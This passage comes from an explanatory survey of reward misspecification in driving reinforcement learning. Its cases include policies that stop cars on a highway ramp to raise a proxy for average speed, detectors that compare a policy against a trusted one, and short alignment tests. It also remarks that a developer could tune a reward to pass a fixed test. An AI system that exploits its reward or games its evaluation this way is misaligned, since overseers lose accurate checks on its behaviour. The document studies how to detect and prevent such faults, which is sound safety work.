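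When the system wrote only one reward per round, eight of ten cars stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. Only three stayed within the limits when a language model's comments replaced the person's. A few remarks from a person made a large difference, even though the vision-language model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs and the judges agreed with each other on 79%.

The coefficient probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues later tested how well it predicted which of two rewards would train the preferred policy, and it did comfortably better than guessing only once it had about 100 comparisons. Each round of the experiment produced ten, so even the last round of filtering had only thirty. The comparisons also came from the vision-language model, so the test measured how well the coefficient predicts that model's preferences, not directly those of people.

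### Drives that nobody ranked

A reward's coefficient describes only the drives in the sample, but training favours the drives with the highest return, whether or not they were sampled. In the parked-car example, suppose the designer lowers the return for a crash from −50 to −100. The car that crashes on one trip in ten now averages −1, which puts it below the parked car, and the coefficient rises to a perfect 1. But a car that crashes on one trip in twenty averages 4.5 under the same reward. The reward places any car that crashes less than once in eleven trips above the parked car, a result nearly everyone would find appalling. The ranking included no such car, so the coefficient couldn't reveal the problem.

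More pairs help only if they include different kinds of driving. Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 runs in the grid world had a correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 runs. This suggests that a small sample may be adequate, but both sets came from the same sort of half-trained policies, so the result is little help in predicting what a fully trained policy might do. A sample of half-trained cars may not include any that circle a roundabout to collect points, and a reward that encourages this could still rank the whole sample correctly.

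In the Gran Turismo experiments, rewards that closely matched on recorded drives still trained different behaviour. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of two poor rewards until they correlated almost perfectly with a successful one on a varied set of recorded laps. One of the adjusted rewards then trained better cars. The other produced cars that finished in better positions but collided more than those trained on the successful reward.

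Engineers can reduce this problem by adding the finished policy's drives to the sample and asking people to rank them against better ones. This repeats Ng's comparison with a human driver over many pairs, with the same precautions. The pairs that the reward function ranks differently from people show where it is misspecified.

A policy can get stuck in a local optimum even when its reward ranks all drives correctly. The reward in the junction example ranks skilled crossing above waiting, and waiting above a beginner's crossing, as people would. Its coefficient is therefore 1, but the car that is slow to gain skill still ends up waiting. The coefficient is also the same for rewards that differ only in potential-based shaping, even if the car learns to drive in a day with one and is still parked after a month with the other.

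### When the raters and the rule disagree

The coefficient also treats the person's judgement as the standard. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, describe an experiment where this assumption matters. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable and the car must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. They defined the correct action in each as the one that harms the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two college raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used PPO to train a policy mostly on the learned reward.

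The policy trained on human feedback followed the rule in only 42.5% of test scenarios. A policy trained on a hand-written reward instead peaked at 90.3%, so PPO could learn the rule. Mbrice and colleagues report that the feedback-trained policy chose self-sacrifice over the option with the fewest casualties in about half the scenarios. They conclude that the raters rewarded heroism and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the model learned these values faithfully.

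On that reading, the rule was a poor description of what the raters wanted. They may have had good reasons to depart from it. The researchers describe the rule as minimising total casualties, but its labels count only pedestrians, and a rater might reasonably care about passengers too. Or the raters may have made bad judgments that they would regret after seeing the casualty figures. No reward metric can show which explanation is right, because the disagreement is about what the car should do.

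The learned reward may also have misrepresented the raters. In a graph caption, Mbrice and colleagues describe it as overfitting "human preference noise", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it learned the raters' values faithfully. The policy did swerve right but never left, although the rule required swerving left in half of all scenarios. A dislike of swerving wouldn't explain this difference unless swerving right usually meant sacrificing the people in the car. A policy that always swerved left would have followed the rule in 50% of the 200 scenarios, more often than the trained policy did in the test.

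The study reports no check of the learned reward against rater choices held out of training. An engineer could set aside some of the raters' comparisons and use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to score both the learned reward and the casualty rule against them. A high score for the learned reward and a low one for the rule would show that the raters wanted something other than the rule, while a low score for the learned reward would show that the model had failed to learn what they wanted. It would also help to know how often the two raters agreed, since a single reward can't match both of them on the pairs where they differ.

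## Automated cars that stop merging to keep traffic fast

A reward function can rank ordinary drives as people do and still lead to bad driving when a policy learns to maximise it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) demonstrated this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with simulated cars joining a highway. They rewarded a policy for fast traffic, and it learned to stop the cars it controlled before they merged, so that cars already on the highway didn't have to make room. Later researchers have used the same task to test ways of preventing such behaviour or repairing the reward.

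### Fast traffic and stranded passengers

Most cars in the simulation follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving. Each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. The policy controls how hard a few automated cars accelerate or brake, based on the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

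The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which looks harmless because faster traffic usually shortens commutes.

Pan and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using neural networks of many sizes. The small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. The large ones stopped the automated cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down. But the average commute became much longer because people were stuck on the ramp.

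Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the two cars merge, all 20 travel at 26 m/s. If they stop, the other 18 travel at 30 m/s, and the average over all 20 cars is

$$\frac{18 \times 30 + 2 \times 0}{20} = 27 \text{ m/s}.$$

Stopping therefore earns more proxy reward, but it makes the average trip longer. Over one kilometre, everyone's trip takes about 38 seconds if the ramp cars merge. If they stop, 18 trips take 33 seconds, but two people are still waiting after five minutes, which already brings the average to 60 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, while its travel time grows without limit.

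Jaeger and colleagues' parked cars had almost certainly stalled, whereas the cars on the ramp earn more by standing still.

### Why the behaviour changed suddenly

The policies' reluctance to merge increased suddenly rather than gradually as the networks grew. At a certain size, the proxy reward rose rapidly and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing. An engineer who extrapolated from tests of a few small networks would not have predicted it.

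The experiments do not isolate the cause, but a car on a ramp has few useful compromises. If it hesitates and then joins at low speed, it disrupts traffic more than a clean merge would. In the example above, a hesitant merge might lower the average speed to 24 m/s, which is worse than both merging well and not merging. A learner that improves in small steps could settle on merging well, while one that gets past the low rewards for hesitant merges would stop merging altogether.

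Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more general explanation for jumps of this kind. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is the discounted share of time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Up to a constant factor, the expected return is then a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

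If there are finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat faces and corners. The corners are policies that make no random choices, and a weighted sum like this one always has a maximum at a corner. As the proxy becomes slightly less accurate, the best corner may stay the same until another corner scores higher, and then the best policy changes abruptly to a quite different one. This explains why a small error in a reward can have a large effect, but not why the cars stopped merging at a particular network size.

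The precision of the policy's actions also mattered. In another traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed and rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same, so monitoring only the proxy would not have revealed the decline.

### Three types of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three types. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. An *ontological* misspecification measures the same concept in a different way, such as using average speed instead of commute time to measure congestion. A misspecification of *scope* measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. For example, if a city monitors speeds only on its highways, it may push congestion onto local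 streets.

They tried four such proxies in traffic, on the merging road and on a highway bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one.

| Type | Fault in the traffic proxy | Effect of more capable policies on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Sudden fall |
| Ontological | Average speed in place of commute time | Sudden fall |
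| Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden fall |

The types need different repairs. New weights can fix a misweighted reward, but they would not fix the average-speed proxy. A heavier penalty for acceleration could make the problem worse, because a stopped car doesn't accelerate and the traffic passing it has less reason to brake.

The whole study covered nine proxies in four settings: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine lowered the true reward as policies became more capable, four of them abruptly. The researchers constructed these proxies to study the problem, so the count does not estimate how often real designers make such mistakes. The results show that a faulty proxy can be harmless, at least over the range of policies they tried.

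### A stall can hide a bad reward

The small networks earned less proxy reward than the large ones but served people better. Judged by the proxy, they had settled on a policy that could still be improved, so an engineer might reasonably switch to a larger network and would then get cars that strand their passengers. The fault in the reward had stayed hidden because the small networks were too weak to exploit it.

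It is unclear whether the small networks could not represent the better-scoring policy or failed to find it. One could test this by training a small network to imitate a large one that stops on the ramp, then training it further on average speed. If it kept stopping and scored higher than before, it had merged earlier because training failed to find the better policy. If it couldn't copy the behaviour, it was probably too small to represent that policy.

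The effect complicates Ng's comparison with a human driver. Suppose traffic averages 26.2 m/s when a person merges and 26 m/s when the small network does. The person scores higher, so by this test the engineer should work on the learning algorithm. Once the algorithm improves, the policy stops on the ramp and traffic averages 27 m/s. The person now scores lower, so the test now indicates that the reward is the problem. The engineer therefore has to repeat the comparison whenever training improves.

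Engineers can also use this to test a reward before relying on it. They can train a larger network on it for longer, or allow finer control, and watch what the car does in the simulator. If the car starts behaving badly as its return rises, the reward has a fault. A more capable policy might still reveal a fault even when the car behaves well in this test.

Karwowski and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation on many small artificial problems with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation for the proxy increased. They propose stopping the optimisation early to avoid the fall. On the ramp, this would mean accepting a policy that still merges even though it hasn't maximised average speed. Stopping early helps only as long as nobody later improves the training without checking the reward again.

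### Checking a policy against a trusted one

Pan and colleagues also built a benchmark, *Polynomaly*, for detecting bad policies without access to the true reward. A detector must separate acceptable policies from problematic ones by using a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. For the task with average speed as the proxy, the trusted policy was a network with one hidden layer of four units.

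The basic detectors work like this in traffic:

1. Run the suspect policy for five rollouts of 270 steps each.
2. Every ten steps, record the probabilities that the suspect policy gives to its possible actions.
3. Feed the same state to the trusted policy and record its probabilities.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Combine the distances into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

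One of the distances is the *Hellinger distance*, which Pan and colleagues define as

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\int \left(\sqrt{dP} - \sqrt{dQ}\right)^2.$$

The first distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the policies never choose the same action. If there were only two actions, and the suspect braked 90% of the time where the trusted policy braked 10%, the distance would be 0.4. The other distance, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, compares each policy's probabilities with the average of the two, and it also grows as the probabilities differ more.

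Pan and colleagues judged the detectors mainly by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Traffic task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
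|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The two detectors that used the mean performed close to chance in the study's best-known case, where cars stop on the ramp. The third detector, which used the range, did better, perhaps because a policy can agree with the trusted one for most of a drive and differ sharply at the ramp. But it did little better than chance when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task in the full benchmark, which also includes a pandemic task with 13 policies.

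The samples are also very small. The first row of the table has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly. Each acceptable policy appears in a third of the pairs, so adding or removing one could change the result considerably.

A second measure, the *F-1 score*, makes the first row look less impressive. It combines precision, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors reached 0.824 on this task, using whichever threshold gave the best result. Flagging all ten policies without looking at them gives a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, and therefore

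$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} \approx 0.824.$$

One of the researchers labelled every policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous policies, which are probably the hardest to judge and which an engineer would still have to decide about. The labels also don't record why a policy scored badly. A network that had learned too little could be labelled problematic, as could one that exploited the proxy, so detecting a problematic policy would not show whether learning had stalled or the reward was misspecified.

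The detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, and a policy can differ because it is better. A car that spots a gap early and speeds up to meet it may get a high anomaly score if the trusted policy always merges late. A high score is a reason to watch the car's drives and ask people which policy they prefer, but it is not enough to reject the policy.

### Comparing where the cars end up

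Small differences in action can also add up, so a car that brakes only slightly harder than the trusted policy at each step may still end up stopped on the ramp. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare occupancy measures, which include the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there.

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. In the merge simulator, they confirmed that higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when traffic is human-like. When they optimised speed, the policy reached situations that human drivers hardly ever create, such as a car waiting indefinitely on a ramp, and the correlation no longer held. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation on the same task, but both results can be right because the correlation depends on who is driving,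 and Pan and colleagues measured it on drives by policies trained on the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* accordingly. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some *base policy*, here an imitation of human driving, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. To prevent this, they train the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

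Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is its standard deviation under the base policy, and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward. The closer $r$ is to 1, the further the policy may move from human-like driving. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ grows quickly when a policy spends time in situations that the base policy rarely visits. If human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends 60%, that difference alone makes $\chi^2$ about 359. The *KL divergence*, a more common measure, would be about 3.5.

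The paper proves that if this penalised score rises above the base policy's proxy return, the true reward has risen too. The proof doesn't guarantee that training can achieve this rise. It also requires the policy to stay within situations that the base policy sometimes visits, which rules out good manoeuvres that no human driver tries.

The exact divergence is impractical to calculate, so they estimate it with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. These are the median true rewards over five training runs in the merge task, where less negative is better:

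| Training method | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Imitate human driving (base policy) | −2.28 |
| Maximise average speed | −57.38 |
| Maximise speed, stay close to base in actions | −1.29 |
| Maximise speed, stay close to base in states and actions | −1.15 |
| Maximise the true reward | −0.93 |

The policy in the second row began as a copy of the base policy, so it drove in a human-like way at first and stopped doing so after it was trained on speed. This is much stronger evidence against the reward than a policy that never learned to merge would be.

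In traffic, comparing states as well as actions improved the result only a little. The advantage was clearer in the insulin and pandemic tasks, where the action-based penalties did not improve on the base policy. Both penalties may look better in the table than they would in practice, because it reports the best strength for each, chosen using the true reward. An engineer without the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

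### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A penalty for unusual driving keeps the policy away from a fault in the reward but leaves the fault in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the reward itself. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, adds a learned correction $g$ to the designer's proxy:

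$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects 19 of its drives in the traffic task. It pairs each of these with each of 19 drives by a reference policy, which imitates a few human-like demonstrations, to produce 361 preference comparisons. A neural network then learns the correction from all the comparisons collected so far.

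Many corrections could fit the same comparisons, so the method favours small ones. Where the proxy already ranks a pair of drives correctly, the method aims to leave both rewards unchanged. Where the proxy ranks them wrongly, the method corrects the order, preferably by lowering the worse drive's reward rather than raising the better one's. On the ramp, this means lowering the reward for holding the car still. Raising the reward for everything the reference policy did could lead later policies to copy its mistakes.

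Cars trained with the repaired reward did better than the reference policy under the true reward. Training new policies on it, and training them for longer, gave equal or better results. This is encouraging because stronger optimisation had exposed the original fault. In the insulin task, however, much longer training eventually made the policy worse.

Traffic was also the only one of the four tasks in which the method did not beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. After two rounds, learning a reward from scratch did about as well, so starting from the designer's flawed proxy may have saved few comparisons here.

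The researchers generated these preferences from the true reward instead of asking people, and added random errors that became less likely as the difference between two drives grew. At a minute per pair, one round would take a person about six hours. People might also disagree about how long a driver should wait to avoid slowing the traffic behind. The experiment shows that comparisons can repair this reward when they reflect a consistent standard, but human judgements may not be that consistent.

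The method looks for errors in the drives of the policy it has just trained, so it can also miss a fault in the reward if training stalls before the policy learns to exploit it. If the policy is too weak to discover that stopping earns more reward, its drives all show cars merging, and no comparison gives the method a reason to lower the reward for stopping. A larger network trained later on the same "repaired" reward could still learn to wait on the ramp.

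## A short driving test for a finished policy

Checking a policy against a trusted one requires a trusted policy and many recorded decisions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked in *Value Alignment Verification* whether a person could instead question a finished agent, as an examiner tests a learner driver. They wanted a single short set of questions to show whether any agent shares that person's values. They proved that such tests exist under certain assumptions, one of which fails for a policy whose learning has stalled.

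### What the test has to establish

Brown and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ *$\epsilon$-value aligned* if, in every state $s$,

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $R$ is the person's reward function, $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the policy's expected return under $R$ from state $s$, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest expected return any policy could achieve from that state. In the invented junction example, waiting has an expected return of 2 and skilled driving has one of 8.5. The waiting car falls 6.5 short, so it is aligned only if the person tolerates a loss that large.

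A stalled policy and a policy with a misspecified reward can both fail this definition, because it depends only on how well the car performs as measured by the person's reward. The definition is also demanding, because "every state" includes some that the car would hardly ever reach, such as standing sideways across a motorway lane.

Measuring the loss directly would take far too many drives. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is *rational*, meaning that it only takes actions that are optimal under some reward function $R'$. A tester who knows enough about $R'$ can work out how the agent will behave, even in untested situations.

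### Three questions about progress and closeness

The person's and the agent's reward functions must both be weighted sums of the same features, $R(s) = \mathbf{w}^T\phi(s)$. The features can be complicated, and a neural network can learn them.

Suppose there are only two. A drive earns $w_1$ points for each 100 metres of progress and $w_2$ points for each second spent too close to another car. A person compares three pairs of drives:

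| Question | Preferred drive | Other drive | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 m, 0 s too close | 600 m, 0 s too close | $w_1 > 0$ |
| 2 | 800 m, 2 s too close | 1,000 m, 6 s too close | $w_2 < -0.5\,w_1$ |
| 3 | 1,000 m, 3 s too close | 400 m, 1 s too close | $w_2 > -3\,w_1$ |

Without discounting, the preferred drive in question 2 has a reward of $8w_1 + 2w_2$ and the other has $10w_1 + 6w_2$, which gives the inequality in the last column. Each answer rules out half the plane of possible weights, on one side of a line through the origin. The three answers together leave a wedge of weights for which one second spent too close cancels the reward for between 50 and 300 metres of progress.

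Question 1 is redundant, because any weights that satisfy the other two inequalities have a positive $w_1$. Brown and colleagues find such questions by linear programming, removing one inequality at a time and checking whether the rest still imply it. Without question 1, the finished test has two questions.

An agent with weights of 1 and −1 passes. An agent with weights of 1 and −0.2 gets question 2 wrong because it prefers the tailgating drive, and one with weights of 1 and −5 gets question 3 wrong because it is too cautious. An agent with two zero weights is indifferent between the drives in every pair. It should fail, and does, because any driving would be optimal for it.

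Passing the test proves alignment only if every reward left in the wedge leads to driving that the person considers best. Suppose the person's weights are 1 and −1, so they would accept one second too close to gain 200 metres. An agent with weights of 1 and −2.5 passes the test but would refuse that trade. If that choice can arise on the road, the test needs another question to rule out such agents.

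To find all the necessary inequalities, Brown and colleagues go through every state $s$ and compare each best action $a$ with each worse action $b$:

$$\mathbf{w}^T\big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0.$$

The vector $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ contains the discounted total of each feature that the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then drives optimally under the person's reward. The *aligned reward polytope* is the region that satisfies all these inequalities. If an agent's reward lies inside it, every policy optimal for that reward is also optimal for the person's.

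Two preference questions were enough for a proof in a small grid world where the reward was +50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step on open ground and −50 for each step in water. The first tested whether the agent preferred reaching the goal to continuing across open ground, and the second tested whether it preferred crossing open ground to crossing water.

### Which questions can prove alignment

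For a rational agent that shares the person's features, the tester can prove exact alignment ($\epsilon = 0$) in several ways. The easiest is to ask for the agent's weights and check them against the inequalities. If the agent can only report its reward in individual states, the tester can recover the weights from at most $k$ well-chosen states, where $k$ is the number of features. The agent's estimates of future return also suffice, though they take more queries. The tester can also ask for the agent's preferences between drives, as in the example.

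A tester who sees only a policy's actions, and assumes nothing else about the policy, cannot prove that it is aligned. The policy may choose at random, so it could act correctly in a test and still act wrongly in the same state later. A car that stops for a pedestrian 99% of the time has a 37% chance of stopping in all of 100 repetitions. More repetitions lower that chance, but no finite number brings it to zero. An engineer who can read the action probabilities directly from the network avoids this problem, but would have to read them in every state, and there are infinitely many states because a car's position and speed vary continuously.

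### Choosing situations to test

Many policies output only actions, so Brown and colleagues also devised three tests that use actions but don't prove that the agent is aligned with the person's reward. An agent passes each test if its action is optimal under that reward in every state the tester chose.

One test uses *critical states*, where the choice of action matters a great deal. A state is critical if

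$$Q_R^*(s,a^*) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a} Q_R^*(s,a) > t.$$

Here $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and continuing optimally, $a^*$ is the best action, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $t$ is a threshold that the tester picks. Suppose a car has three options, and pulling out in front of a lorry lowers the return by 300 points while the other two don't lower it. The best action's return is then 100 points above the average of the three. On an empty road, the difference would be close to zero.

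Another test uses only the states that produced the non-redundant inequalities. The last test uses ideas from *machine teaching*, the study of how to choose the best examples for a learner. It finds a few drives that would teach the person's reward efficiently, then checks the agent's action at each step of those drives.

Brown and colleagues tried these tests on misaligned agents in grid worlds of various sizes. The critical-state test needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward was no more complex, because many states were critical for the same reason. The inequality-based test needed few questions but passed some misaligned agents. The teaching-based test was nearly perfectly accurate and needed more questions than the inequality-based test but fewer than the critical-state test.

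These results may not carry over to policies that stopped learning early, because every agent in the experiment was optimal for some randomly chosen reward. An optimal agent makes the same mistake wherever the same trade-off arises, so one question can cover many states. A policy that stopped learning early might give way correctly at one junction and not at the next, so dropping a question that looks redundant might leave the mistake undetected.

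All three tests also require the tester to know the best actions under the person's reward. Nobody can calculate these in city traffic, so a driving instructor would have to judge which actions are best.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of critical states in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* and tested it on simulated highway driving. They trained one policy for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute drive, or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw critical states said significantly more often that they would take control from the less-trained policy. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but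 not significantly.

Huang and colleagues calculated the critical states from each policy's own estimates of return, whereas Brown and colleagues used the person's reward. If a policy's estimates give a junction little importance, it won't be among the ten, and people may not notice that it is missing. In a related experiment with the video game Pong, leaving out a state that people considered critical did not significantly lower their trust.

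### Six questions in a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues next tried preference questions in a simulator where a car shares the road with another vehicle. People usually can't write down their own weights, so a program picks informative pairs of drives, collects a person's answers and estimates the weights. It then discards duplicate and redundant questions. It also discards any pair whose estimated difference in return is below $\epsilon$, so that an agent doesn't fail for disagreeing about two drives that are almost equally good.

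In the main experiment, a hidden reward formula supplied the answers in place of the person. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 answered questions. Accuracy rose with the number of answers collected, but improved little beyond 50.

The "agents" were only sets of reward weights, and none controlled a car. Brown and colleagues counted a set as aligned if it agreed with the hidden formula on a pool of more than 1,000 questions, leaving out near-ties. They aimed for about half of the sets to be aligned, so guessing would be right roughly half the time. The experiment therefore shows that a short quiz can predict the result of a much longer one, but it provides no evidence about how a trained policy would drive after passing.

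In a pilot study with real preferences, which the researchers provided themselves, accuracy peaked at 72% as $\epsilon$ varied. The test failed too many aligned agents when $\epsilon$ was low and passed too many misaligned ones when it was high. The researchers labelled each set of weights as aligned or misaligned by judging whether a drive that was optimal under those weights seemed reasonable. They call this "unjustified", because weights that produce one sensible drive may still lead to bad driving in situations that the drive never reached. Some of the test's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

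The choice of questions can also make the test too strict. Some questions compare two bad drives, and an agent that ranks two crashes differently from the person would fail even if it never crashed.

### A stalled car can pass

A driving policy outputs steering and throttle, so it cannot directly answer a preference question. An engineer would have to answer for it, most naturally with the reward function used to train it. That works if the policy is optimal under this reward, but if learning has stalled, the policy can pass when it should fail. The waiting car at the junction would wrongly pass because its reward function already ranks drives as people do.

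The proof requires the policy to be optimal under the reward used to determine the answers, and a stalled policy isn't. It isn't enough for the policy to be rational in the formal sense, which only means optimal under some reward, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

Using the policy's estimates of future return would not help. The tester recovers the reward from them with

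$$R'(s) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,E\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This equation holds for accurate predictions of any policy's return, good or bad. If PPO's second network predicts the stalled car's return accurately, the calculation gives back the training reward, and the car passes again.

An engineer could instead infer a reward from the car's behaviour. For the waiting car, the inferred reward would probably favour waiting and so fail the test. This would correctly reject the car, but the engineer might then try to fix the reward it was trained on, which has nothing wrong with it.

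Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can verify a rational agent's alignment across infinitely many environments by observing it in two artificial ones. In each state, the agent can stay put or gamble between the best and worst states. If a state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, an aligned agent might stay when the chance of the best outcome is 0.65 and gamble when it is 0.75. The tester needs to see the agent's choice in every state of both environments. The proof assumes a rational agent, which would choose optimally even in these strange environments. There is no reason to expect that of a network that has only learned to drive in CARLA.

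Testing for a loss of up to $\epsilon$ does not solve the problem either. Brown and colleagues suggest that this version could accommodate slightly irrational agents, but it does so by removing near-ties from the questions, and the waiting car's reward gives the right answer to all the questions that remain. They leave relaxing the assumption that agents are rational to future work. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes more generally that an agent can learn the optimal values perfectly and still act suboptimally once deployed.

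The test is still useful for auditing a reward function. If the reward lies inside the aligned region but the car drives badly, the engineer should look for a fault in the learning. If the reward lies outside that region but the car drives acceptably, the policy may not have learned to exploit the reward's fault yet, as with the small networks that kept merging. An engineer can therefore learn more by checking the reward against preference questions and testing the policy's actions separately.

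### Later tests that drop the assumption

One option is to measure how well a reward explains a policy before relying on it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares two predictions of a policy's actions. The first assumes that the policy pursues a given reward with whatever level of competence fits best, and the second is a random guess. Suppose a mouse chooses between two directions and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The first prediction is then better by 0.19. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the figure is 0.69, the maximum for two options.

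A car that always waits when skilled crossing would be better also scores 0.69, because the measure treats consistently choosing the worst option as just as goal-directed as consistently choosing the best. MacDermott and colleagues describe a signed version, which would give this car −0.69, showing that it isn't optimising the reward. They tested their measure only in small experiments.

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) examines a policy's actions without assuming that they serve any goal. The method uses a model of the environment to calculate two estimates of the probability of staying safe from each state. The optimistic estimate assumes that the policy makes the best possible choice in every untested state, and the pessimistic one assumes the worst. The method then checks which action the policy takes in the states where the choice matters most, fixes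 those actions in the model and recalculates. As the two estimates converge, they show where the policy is safe.

In a grid world with 196 states and a pool of lava, 33 queries were enough to classify every state. The policy was certain to avoid the lava from 145 of the states. It had always started from the same place in training. A second policy, trained from random starting states, avoided the lava wherever that was possible. This fits the theory that learners need varied starting points.

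Pranger and colleagues can prove results from a policy's actions because they assume it is deterministic, so one query shows what it does in a state. They also need a finite model of the environment, which is hard to build for traffic. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group, which could miss unsafe behaviour. They tested for safety but say the method can easily use reward instead. It could then calculate how far a policy's return falls below the best possible, which would directly reveal a stall.

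Researchers have tested full driving systems with *metamorphic testing*, which *Gimitest* (2026) describes as a way to test software when nobody can specify the correct output. The tester instead checks a relation between two runs. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The researchers began with scenes where a person could confirm that the car took the best path, then added or moved obstacles and vehicles in ways meant to leave that path the best one. If the car still arrived safely but took a clearly different path, they counted the decision as non-optimal. From six starting scenes, their method found an average total of 63.9 such scenes, against 35.4 for the best alternative.

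The test needs only the car's path, so it could work on a single policy trained by reinforcement learning, although Apollo is not one. It would find policies that drive well in one scene and badly in a nearly identical one. It would not work on a policy that keeps the car parked everywhere, because it needs a good drive to start from.

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) replaces one action in a robot's plan with an unrelated one and plans the rest again. If the new plan is shorter, the original was not optimal. This check could miss the unskilled car's stall at the junction. If a tester made the car go and then handed control back to its policy, the car would earn −5 on average, less than the 2 it gets for waiting. A better driver would have to take over after the change to show that going can earn more than waiting.

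Other researchers keep the tests short but measure safety instead of agreement with a person's values. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) selects a fixed set of usually fewer than 100 scenarios that keeps the error in the overall evaluation small, and tries the method on cars cutting in. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested Comma AI's commercially available OpenPilot in simulated highway traffic. It warns against fixed sets because developers regularly update driving policies, and repeated testing on the same scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence. A developer who knew the six questions in Brown and colleagues' shortest perfect test could adjust a reward until it passed.

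## Showing people what highway agents have learned

People can also look for faults by watching a trained policy drive. But most driving is uneventful, and a video shows what the car does but not why. Researchers have therefore built tools that pick out revealing moments or display the estimated return of each action. Most tests use simple simulated roads, where the car can do only a few things, such as change lanes, speed up or slow down.

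### Decisive moments and reward bars

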